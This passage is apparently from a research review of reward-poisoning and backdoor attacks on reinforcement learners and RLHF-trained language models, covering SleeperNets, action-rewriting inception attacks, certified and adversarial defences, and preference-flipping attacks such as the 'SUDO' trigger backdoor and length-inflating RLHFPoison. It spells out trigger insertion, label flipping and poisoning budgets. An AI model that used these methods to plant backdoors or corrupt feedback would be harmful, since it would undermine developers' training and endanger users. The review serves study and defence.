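Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on six tasks with three runs each. The agent took the target action every time it saw the trigger, and its normal performance was at least 96.5 percent of an unpoisoned agent's. A version of TrojDRL that does not override the agent's actions succeeded between 57.2 and 99.8 percent of the time.

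The formula may not explain all of this advantage. On Highway Merge, a driving task, Rathbun and colleagues turned off the term that cancels the value of the next state. With 0.5 percent of steps poisoned and a constant of 20, SleeperNets still succeeded almost every time, while TrojDRL succeeded 57 percent of the time with a constant of 40. SleeperNets still applied the correction on the preceding step and let the attacker choose changes after seeing the whole episode.

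### Backdoors with rewards in the normal range

SleeperNets may need very large reward changes. In the example above, raising γ to 0.99 changes the altered reward from −9 to −99. On the Atari game Q*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, the altered rewards of SleeperNets and TrojDRL ranged from about −5 to 6. A range check would detect them, and many training programs already clip rewards to a fixed range.

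Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, prove that changing rewards within the normal range is not always enough to create a backdoor. In the same example, the attacker can raise the target action's reward to 1 but cannot lower the other action's reward below 0, so the other action is still worth 9. The attack also fails in the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, because later rewards again outweigh the largest change the attacker can make. Forcing the agent to try the target action more often does not help, because the action's consequences remain the same.

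The new attack falsifies the record of what the agent did. After the agent takes an action that leads to a good outcome, the attacker inserts the trigger into the stored observation and replaces the action with the target action. The agent then learns that the target action leads to good outcomes when the trigger is present. In the example, the target action now appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, while the other action is worth 9. The attacker finds suitable steps by training its own Q-network on the agent's experience.

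The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the four tasks that appear in both papers.

| Task | SleeperNets, any reward | SleeperNets, normal range | Inception, normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 55.6% | 100% |
| Highway Merge | 100% | 1.5% | 61.6% |

The first column comes from separate experiments, so the range limit may not explain the whole difference. The attacker could poison 10 percent of the steps on Highway Merge, so a small poisoned share does not explain the failure there.

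Most of the new attack's strength comes from rewriting actions. On CAGE-2, a task about defending a computer network, the attack succeeded 93 percent of the time, but it succeeded less than 5 percent of the time when the attacker changed only observations and rewards. Its budget therefore cannot be compared with those of the attacks on Hopper, because there is no way to convert a rewritten action into an equivalent number of changed rewards.

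The differences between tasks fit the theory of value gaps. In Breakout, doing nothing for one step usually does little harm, and all the attacks worked. In Frogger, one move in the wrong direction can end the game, and SleeperNets with normal-range rewards never succeeded when it poisoned 0.3 percent of steps. Highway Merge has no negative rewards, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode at once. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that developers could use such features to make backdoors harder to implant. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend rewards that create large value gaps.

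## Tests and guarantees for learners built to resist poisoning

A learner can be designed to resist reward poisoning by trying to estimate the true rewards, or by training on poisoned rewards in advance. Some of these learners have a proven limit on the damage an attack can do, while others have only good test results against the attacks their designers tried.

### Working backwards to the true rewards

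Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a defence against an attacker who knows the environment and may change rewards by any amount. The attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by Euclidean distance, that gives the target policy a score at least ε† higher than every other policy's. A policy's score is its expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ.

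The learner receives the complete poisoned reward function and knows how actions lead from state to state. It considers every set of true rewards that such an attacker would have turned into the rewards it received, and solves

maximize over policies π: the lowest score of π under any of those possible true rewards

Their example has one state and seven actions, of which the attacker changes three. The fourth action is the target, and the margin is 1.

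| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 |
| Fourth (target) | 3 | 8 |
| Seventh | 9 | 7 |

The learner observes two actions that are worse than the best one by exactly 1. A minimal attack leaves this trace because the attacker has no reason to make the gap larger than the required margin. The attack also adds to the target action's reward exactly what it takes from the other two, here 3 + 2 = 5. This leaves the total unchanged, so the learner can calculate that the three true rewards add up to 22 without knowing how much the attacker moved.

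If the learner took the target action more often than one of the other two, its worst-case reward could be arbitrarily low, because the attacker could have shifted any amount of reward from that other action to the target. The best policy that avoids this takes each of the three actions a third of the time. It earns 22/3, or about 7.3, however much reward the attacker shifted, while a learner without the defence earns 3.

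This caution has a price. Alternating between the first and seventh actions would earn 9.5 here, but it guarantees only 7.

With several states, the learner looks for single deviations from the target policy that lower the poisoned score by exactly ε†. For each one, let Γ(π) be the amount by which the score of π rises when we undo one unit of the poisoning aimed at that deviation. The learner then solves

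maximize the poisoned score of π, subject to Γ(π) ≥ 0 for every such deviation

This is a linear programme whose variables are the frequencies with which the learner visits states and takes actions, so standard software can solve it. The resulting policy's true score is at least as high as its poisoned score. The learner can calculate the poisoned score and use it as a certificate, meaning a guaranteed lower bound on the true score.

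In a four-state chain with a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy scored 0.34 and the target policy −0.42. The defence scored 0.03, which recovers about 59 percent of the difference. The defence assumes that every policy visits every state. A random jump on 10 percent of moves ensures this in the four-state chain, but the five-state chain from the earlier sections does not meet this assumption.

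### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate sets a floor under the learner's score but does not say how far that score is from the best possible one. Banihashem and colleagues bound this loss separately. If actions don't affect which state comes next, the loss is at most the larger of d and

½ × (loss without the defence + ε†) + d − ε†

where d is the poisoned score that the learner gives up by not following the target policy. In the seven-action example, the loss without the defence is 7 and d is 2/3, so the bound is 3.67. The actual loss is 2.67.

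The defence can also do worse than no defence. If undoing some part of the attack would help the target policy more than the defence policy, then under some true rewards the defence policy falls arbitrarily far behind the target policy. Even then, the defence policy keeps its guaranteed minimum performance, which the target policy lacks.

### Misjudging the margin

A learner is unlikely to know ε†, so it sets an upper bound on the margin it will treat as suspicious. It then calculates the margin from the poisoned rewards as the smallest amount by which the target policy outperforms a single deviation from it.

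In the seven-action example this amount is 1, and any bound of 1 or more leads to the same policy. With a bound of 0.5, the learner treats the rewards as unaltered, takes the target action and earns 3, so underestimating the margin removes the protection entirely.

A high bound can reduce the learner's reward when there is no attack. Suppose the rewards of 10 and 9 are genuine and the bound is 2. Because poisoning could explain the gap of 1, the learner alternates between the two actions and averages 9.5 instead of 10. The large value gaps that Zhang and colleagues recommend would help here too, since the learner treats any gap above its bound as genuine.

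An attacker who knows the bound can choose a larger margin. Raising the margin from 1 to 3 is enough to defeat a learner with a bound of 2, and it increases the size of the attack from 6.2 to 7.8, counting only the three altered actions. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave the choice of bound as an open question in game theory.

The certificate also fails if the attack is slightly larger than necessary. Suppose the attacker lowers the seventh action's reward to 6.9 instead of 7, which makes the attack only about half a percent larger. Only the first action is now exactly 1 below the target, so the learner splits its choices between that action and the target. It calculates a guarantee of 7.5 but earns 6.5.

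Banihashem and colleagues found a milder version of this weakness when they added random noise to the poisoned rewards in two small environments. The noise hid some of the exact margins, so the defence lost part of its benefit, but it still did better than no defence. Accepting approximate margins helped when there was noise, but without noise it made the learner flag untouched actions as possibly poisoned. An attacker who knows how much deviation the learner accepts can also choose changes that just exceed it.

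### When only the largest change counts

In the journal version of *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic consider attackers that measure their changes differently. If the attacker minimizes the sum of the absolute changes, the learner can still compute the best defence efficiently. But if the attacker minimizes the largest single change, which is the quantity a per-step cap limits, there may be no guarantee.

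For example, suppose the learner sees a reward of 7 for the target action and 6 for each of three others. One of the three could truly have earned 6 + t and the target 7 − t, so the attacker had to change both by t. The attacker could then also raise the other two actions from 6 − t to 6 without making the attack any larger by this measure. A learner that takes the truly good action with probability p earns (2p − 1) × t more than it would under the poisoned rewards, which is a loss if p is below one half. The learner can't take each of the three actions at least half the time, so p could be below one half whichever policy it chooses, and the loss could be arbitrarily large because t has no limit. Under the squared measure, the same poisoned rewards would guarantee an average reward of 6.25.

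A known range for the true rewards would limit t. Without one, the defence requires some information about the measure of reward changes that the attacker minimizes. If the only information is that this measure belongs to a broad family that includes both the sum of absolute changes and the squared measure, the learner can avoid the target action altogether and still have a guaranteed minimum performance. Finding the best defence is then NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

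### An attacker who learns about the defence

Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, let both sides revise their choices over T rounds. In their experiments, the attacker's choice is a margin and the defender's choice is the margin it assumes. Each round has the same order of moves:

1. The attacker and the defender choose their settings at the same time.
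2. The environment sets the true rewards, and the attacker alters them.
3. The defender computes a policy from the poisoned rewards.
4. The attacker sees the policy, the defender's setting and the probabilities with which the defender chose it. The defender sees only the true score of its policy.

The attacker knows the true environment and has an unlimited budget. It is adaptive because it learns from earlier rounds how the defender behaves. It alters the whole reward function once per round, so it does not track a Q-table from step to step.

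The defender's algorithm, Exp3-DARP, keeps a probability for each setting and raises the probabilities of those that have scored well. Nika and colleagues measure its regret against the best single setting in hindsight. Over T rounds with D settings, the regret is at most of order √(T × D × ln D). For 20 settings and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 770, ignoring constant factors, or 0.08 per round when scores lie between 0 and 1. If the environment can choose the true rewards adversarially, no defender can improve on order √T, even one that learns the true rewards and the attacker's probabilities after each round.

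Regret can be lower if the true rewards are independent random draws from a fixed distribution and the defender receives that extra information. A second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, then has regret of order log T against an attacker who never changes its setting. Against attackers who learn, the order is T^(1/4) or T^(1/3), depending on their method. For 10,000 rounds, T^(1/4) is 10 and T^(1/3) is about 22, compared with 100 for √T, ignoring constants and logarithms.

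Both algorithms need accurate feedback about true rewards after each round, which a developer may not have if the poisoned channel is the only source of rewards. Low regret also doesn't imply a high score, because even the best setting may protect poorly. The regret calculation holds the attacker's past choices fixed, although an attacker who had faced that one setting throughout would have learned to choose differently.

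Nika and colleagues also prove that defenders with less information can lose a fixed amount per round relative to the best setting. This can happen when a defender ignores the poisoned rewards and learns only from past true ones, or when it uses both but doesn't know which of two attack methods it faces in each round.

In a nine-state navigation task, the regret of Exp3-DARP flattened out over 10,000 rounds, while regret grew linearly for an undefended learner and for one that always assumed a margin of 0.5. Nika and colleagues leave for later work the harder case in which the attacker sees the defender's setting before choosing its own.

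### Training against attackers

Sasnauskas and colleagues do not assume a formula for the attack. They first train their transformer, AT-DPT, on many tasks without an attacker, teaching it to predict the best action from a record of past actions and rewards.

The researchers then create 200 tasks and give each its own attacker. In every round of training, the learner acts for 500 steps while the attackers poison its rewards. Each attacker updates its rule to lower the learner's true reward, with a penalty for exceeding its budget. The learner updates its parameters to predict the best action from the poisoned record, which requires the designers to supply that action. After 20 rounds, the parameters stay fixed and the learner faces new tasks.

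The main tests use five-action bandits in which each action's average reward lies between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a fixed amount to each action's reward, and the budget B limits the square root of the sum of the five squared amounts. With B = 3, the attacker can shift one action's reward by 3 if it leaves the others unchanged. It poisons 40 percent of steps, so that action's average reward moves by 1.2, which is more than any possible gap between two actions' original averages.

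The table shows regret over 500 steps. A learner that chose at random would have a regret of about 167. Each trained attacker learned to attack the kind of learner in its row. The random attack draws its five amounts at random within the same budget.

| Learner | No attack | Trained attacker | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Same transformer, no training against attackers | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
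| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| crUCB, which discards extreme rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Training against attackers cut regret under a trained attack by more than half but made performance slightly worse when there was no attack. The random attack hurt AT-DPT more than the trained attackers did, and AT-DPT's regret under the random attack was the highest in the table. So the trained attackers had not found the worst attack within their budget. One reason may be that each had trained against a different copy of AT-DPT from the one it faced in the test.

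The advantage was also smaller on a 5 × 5 grid with two goals. With 40 percent of steps poisoned, AT-DPT earned an average of 242 per episode against its own attackers, while a policy-gradient learner without special training earned 237 against them. The difference is within the margin of error.

### Adaptive attackers and larger budgets

Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, transformers that take the learner's past interactions as input. The next table compares them with attackers that add fixed amounts to the rewards. B is again 3, and each attacker was trained against the kind of learner it faces.

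| Learner | Fixed, 10% of steps | Adaptive, 10% | Fixed, 40% | Adaptive, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 27.4 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 104.2 |
| AT-DPT trained against fixed attacks | 14.1 | 44.6 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT trained against adaptive attacks | 19.6 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Against Thompson sampling, an adaptive attacker that poisoned 10 percent of steps did about as much damage as a fixed one that poisoned 40 percent. Reading the learner's history mattered most when the attacker could poison only a few steps. The figures for adaptive attacks on the first two learners are uncertain by 15 to 30 points, but for both learners the difference between adaptive and fixed attacks at 10 percent is larger than that uncertainty.

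At 40 percent, the version of AT-DPT trained only against fixed attacks lost most of its protection when the attacker adapted. Training against adaptive attackers restored much of that protection, but regret without an attack rose from 13.8 to 21.3 in these runs.

Another test trained AT-DPT against attackers with a budget of 1 and then raised the budget, with 40 percent of steps poisoned.

| Budget in the test | AT-DPT, trained attacker | Thompson sampling, trained attacker | AT-DPT, random attack | Thompson sampling, random attack |
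|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 | 30.1 | 31.7 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 94.1 | 38.5 | 31.6 |
| 5 | 34.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 54.9 |

Sasnauskas and colleagues read the results for trained attackers as evidence that robustness carries over to stronger attacks. The figures for a budget of 5 support this only weakly. An attacker with a budget of 5 can do everything that one with a budget of 3 can, yet it did less damage to Thompson sampling. The attacker with the larger budget had probably not trained long enough, and in longer runs the larger budget did lead to higher regret for Thompson sampling. The random attack, which needs no training, more than doubled AT-DPT's regret when the budget rose from 1 to 5.

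At a budget of 1, AT-DPT did no better than Thompson sampling. Small changes to the rewards are hard to tell apart from ordinary noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.3, while a change of 3 is easy to notice.

### Certificates that state a budget

Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that AT-DPT's protection would extend to every attack within the budget if training reached an equilibrium, where neither the learner nor any attacker could do better by changing strategy. They do not prove that training reaches one, and the damage from random attacks suggests that it did not in these tests. Without such a proof, low regret against many attackers doesn't rule out a worse attack with the same budget.

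Zhang and colleagues' boundedness theorem rules this out for Q-learning if the per-step cap is below Δ1. Corruption-robust learners have similar guarantees for total perturbation. Banihashem and colleagues' defence allows changes of any size but covers only attackers who minimize those changes in the assumed way.

Other certificates guarantee a learner's behaviour when an attacker alters only a limited number of training records. Banihashem and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Wu and colleagues that does this by combining several policies. For example, a developer could split the data into 50 parts, train a policy on each and let the policies vote on every action. One altered record can affect only one vote, however large the change. If an action wins by 35 votes to 15, an attacker who alters nine records can at most narrow the result to 26 against 24, so the learner still chooses the same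 action.

That argument assumes the attacker cannot influence which data the learner collects later. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Park, Fazel and Dvijotham point out that most research on certified robustness to poisoning concerns attackers who alter part of a dataset before training begins. They instead seek certificates against attackers who adapt while the learner is still receiving data.

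## Evidence from human feedback and deployed systems

A chatbot that learns from its users might use the sentiment of each reply as a reward. Zhang and colleagues imagine one that compliments its users. Most people thank it, which gives it a positive reward, but an attacker replies angrily to teach it that compliments are bad.

In a recommendation system where a click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives 0, an attacker who fakes or withholds clicks cannot choose the size of a reward change, so the attack's strength depends on the share of traffic the attacker controls. Suppose one film gets a click on 30 percent of its appearances and another on 25 percent. If the attacker accounts for a share p of the first film's appearances and never clicks, that film's click rate drops to 0.30 × (1 − p). It falls below the second film's rate once p exceeds one sixth.

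### How a flipped comparison changes the policy

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answers higher rewards. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards and penalise it for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

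The reward model usually assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

Training fits the rewards that make the annotators' choices most likely. If 80 out of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(80/20) = 1.39. If an attacker flips 10 of those 80 choices, the gap shrinks to ln(70/30) = 0.85. After 30 flips the gap is zero, and any further flip gives B the higher reward.

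The effect on the policy is less even. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). The table uses β = 0.1 and a language model that starts out equally likely to give either answer.

| Flipped choices | Reward gap | Chance of answer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 88% |
| 30 | 0 | 50% |
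| 35 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 40 | −0.41 | 2% |

The reward gap shrinks steadily, but the policy barely changes over the first 20 flips and then reverses over the next 20. A gradual change in the reward model can therefore look like a threshold in the policy. In real datasets, most pairs of answers get only one comparison, and the reward model generalizes from similar pairs, so a flip can also affect answers that no annotator has seen.

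A per-step cap does not fit this kind of attack, because the attacker flips choices between two answers instead of setting rewards directly. Each choice can be flipped in only one way, and how far the learned rewards move depends on all the other comparisons. Researchers therefore state the budget as the number or share of comparisons the attacker can flip.

### Experiments with flipped comparisons

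Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator who wants a language model to follow harmful instructions whenever a prompt contains a secret word. They added "SUDO" to the end of some prompts in a public dataset from Anthropic and flipped the preference labels so that the more harmful answer was preferred. They trained reward models and language models based on LLaMA-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

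The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer answer the higher reward.

| Poisoned share | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer above the safe one more often than not when the secret word was present. This rate rose gradually with larger poisoned shares. At both model sizes, the backdoor appeared in the language model only when the poisoned share reached 5 percent, or about 2,100 conversations.

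The reward model's accuracy fell by only about two points as the poisoned share rose from 4 to 5 percent, so accuracy alone does not explain why the backdoor appeared in that range. Rando and Tramèr found that more poisoning also made the reward model more confident in its wrong choices. They also reused the annotators' prompts to train the language model, so with a larger poisoned share it was trained on more prompts containing the secret word. The attack might need a larger share if the developer used fresh prompts.

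The 5 percent threshold also depends on the training setup. With 3 percent poisoning, the attack worked if the language model went through the reinforcement learning data twice, although the backdoor was weaker. It also worked at 3 percent when Rando and Tramèr poisoned only prompts about murder, but it had limited effect on other topics. They tested only a few poisoning rates, so the results could reflect either a true threshold or a steep rise between 4 and 5 percent.

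An attacker may have a less conspicuous goal. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model based on LLaMA-7B give longer answers, which would raise costs for users who pay by length. From the comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, they selected those they could flip with little harm to the model's safety training, then flipped the ones with the largest difference in length. The attack flipped 5 percent of the comparisons.

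| Training data | Average answer length in tokens | Answers longer than the unpoisoned model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| Selected flips | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The random flips also came from comparisons in which the shorter answer had won, so the difference shows the value of choosing carefully among them. Wang and colleagues report their main results for only one poisoned share, so those results cannot show whether the effect has a threshold or grows gradually. Their 5 percent is 16,500 of the 330,000 comparisons in the source dataset, far more labels than the 5 percent in the backdoor experiment.

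Both attacks are non-adaptive, because the attacker finishes changing the data before the victim starts training on it. Wang and colleagues used a reward model to choose which comparisons to flip, but they trained that model beforehand on unpoisoned data, so it contains no information about what the victim has learned.

### How many comparisons an attack needs

Recent theory asks how many comparisons an attacker must add or flip to force a target policy. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds new comparisons and can write answers with any features it likes. Even so, one added comparison has limited influence. Suppose the target reward function gives its preferred answer a reward that is higher by x. The comparison's pull towards the target is then

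x / (1 + exp(x))

This peaks at about 0.28, when x is about 1.28. If x is much larger, the reward model already fits the comparison and learns almost nothing from it. The attacker therefore has to add many moderate comparisons rather than a few extreme ones.

If there are no honest comparisons and the reward is a weighted sum of features, the required number for given target weights is about

λ × (length of the target weight vector)² / 0.28

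where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With λ = 1 and a length of 10, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons. When honest data is present, the upper bounds of Nika and colleagues grow in proportion to its size, as they would if the attack needed a fixed share of the data. But an upper bound does not rule out cheaper attacks. Their lower bound, which applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), subtracts the number of honest comparisons and so gives no information when the honest dataset is large.

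DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target policy moves further from the model's starting policy. This comparison uses the same lower bound, so it is also uninformative for large honest datasets.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who can only flip existing comparisons. They assume that DPO trains a log-linear policy, a much simpler model than a neural network. Each flip then shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy, by an amount that doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. The attacker can therefore calculate these shifts before training and look for flips that together cancel the gradient from the unpoisoned data, which would move the policy away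 from the target.

This leads to a threshold in the number of flips. Let G be the strength of that pull at the target policy, B the largest shift from a single flip, and μ the greatest similarity between the directions of any two shifts. No attack with K flips can cancel the pull exactly if

G² > B² × (K + μ × K × (K − 1))

With B = 1, μ = 0.2 and K = 10, the right side is 28, so ten flips cannot succeed if G is above about 5.3. If all the shifts pointed in the same direction, ten flips could cancel a pull of up to 10. Like the infeasibility thresholds for Q-learning, this condition can only prove that an attack will fail.

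Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They first picked seven comparisons to flip, then defined the target as the policy those flips would produce. Both methods found a successful attack that flipped seven comparisons, or 14 percent. The test shows that an attacker can find the right flips efficiently, but not how many flips a target chosen for other reasons would need.

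The share of data poisoned in earlier experiments may also be larger than necessary. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an optimization method that starts from a poisoned dataset and looks for another that produces the same reward function with fewer flipped labels.

A defender can use the same calculation of each flip's effect. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the learner discards the K comparisons whose flips would shift the gradient most, without trying to identify which ones the attacker altered. The paper bounds the remaining error for every attack of at most K flips. Discarding honest data also causes error, and the version of the bound that can be calculated from the flip effects alone includes both this error and the error from any flips that remain. That version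 is never lower than the worst error K flips can cause in ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the K largest shifts divided by the number of comparisons. The defence can still help in practice, especially when the attacker concentrates on the comparisons with the largest effects.

### Feedback to a system that keeps learning

When a model keeps learning from its users, an attacker can adapt to it. The attacker can't read the model's parameters but can infer some of what it has learned from its answers. For example, a user who downvotes a correct answer only until the model stops giving it is running an adaptive attack. Upvoting a false claim every time it appears is a non-adaptive attack, because the user follows a fixed rule even though the model is still learning.

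*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single ordinary user can cause lasting changes in a model's behaviour for everyone, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. Because the model's answers vary randomly, the user can get it to produce a false claim and then upvote that answer. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts, make generated code less secure and plant false financial news. Rewarding the same kind of answer each time is non-adaptive, but a user could make the attack adaptive by changing prompts and votes as the model changes.

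Neither Rando and Tramèr nor Wang and colleagues tested attackers who respond to the model's progress, so their results don't show whether watching the learner would speed up an attack on human feedback as much as it does on the five-state chain.

### The Tay chatbot

Zhang and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as one real-world example of the threat they study. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and shut it down within about a day because it was posting racist and misogynistic messages. Zhang and colleagues write that a group of users deliberately taught it these remarks, and cite *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how people viewed Tay's personality and actions. Neff and Nagy describe Tay as learning from its interactions with Twitter users, but a chatbot can learn from conversations by imitating them, without any reward.

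Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but gave few technical details. According to Fortune (2016), the company's research executive Peter Lee admitted a "critical oversight" without explaining it. CNN (2016) reported that users could make Tay repeat any statement by telling it to "repeat after me", which requires no learning. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay also added the repeated phrases to its vocabulary. If so, users poisoned the text it learned from, which would still not be reward poisoning.

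Lee also wrote that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people. This could refer to rewards or equally to friendly and hostile conversations. These accounts don't establish that Tay learned from rewards, so the incident is not a confirmed case of reward poisoning.

### The lack of confirmed incidents

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the rewards of a deployed system. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI, includes Tay among its poisoning incidents. Another entry describes how someone flooded a virus-sharing platform with altered copies of one ransomware program in 2020. Some copies could not run, but security tools still classified them as the same ransomware. That incident involved malware classification, and there is no sign that it involved a reward signal.

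The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A case becomes public only if the developer notices the changed behaviour, traces it to poisoned feedback and discloses it. Rando and Tramèr's backdoored reward models were as accurate on ordinary prompts as the unpoisoned one, even with 10 percent of the data poisoned, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the attack. Outsiders also may not know whether a system learns from rewards. Fake ratings on a shopping site, for example, are reward poisoning only if a learner trains on them, not if the site simply averages them.

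The lack of confirmed cases also means that researchers can't compare the budgets in their experiments with those of real attacks. They have no incidents to show whether an attacker could control 5 percent of comparisons, or whether real attackers adjust their feedback as the system learns.
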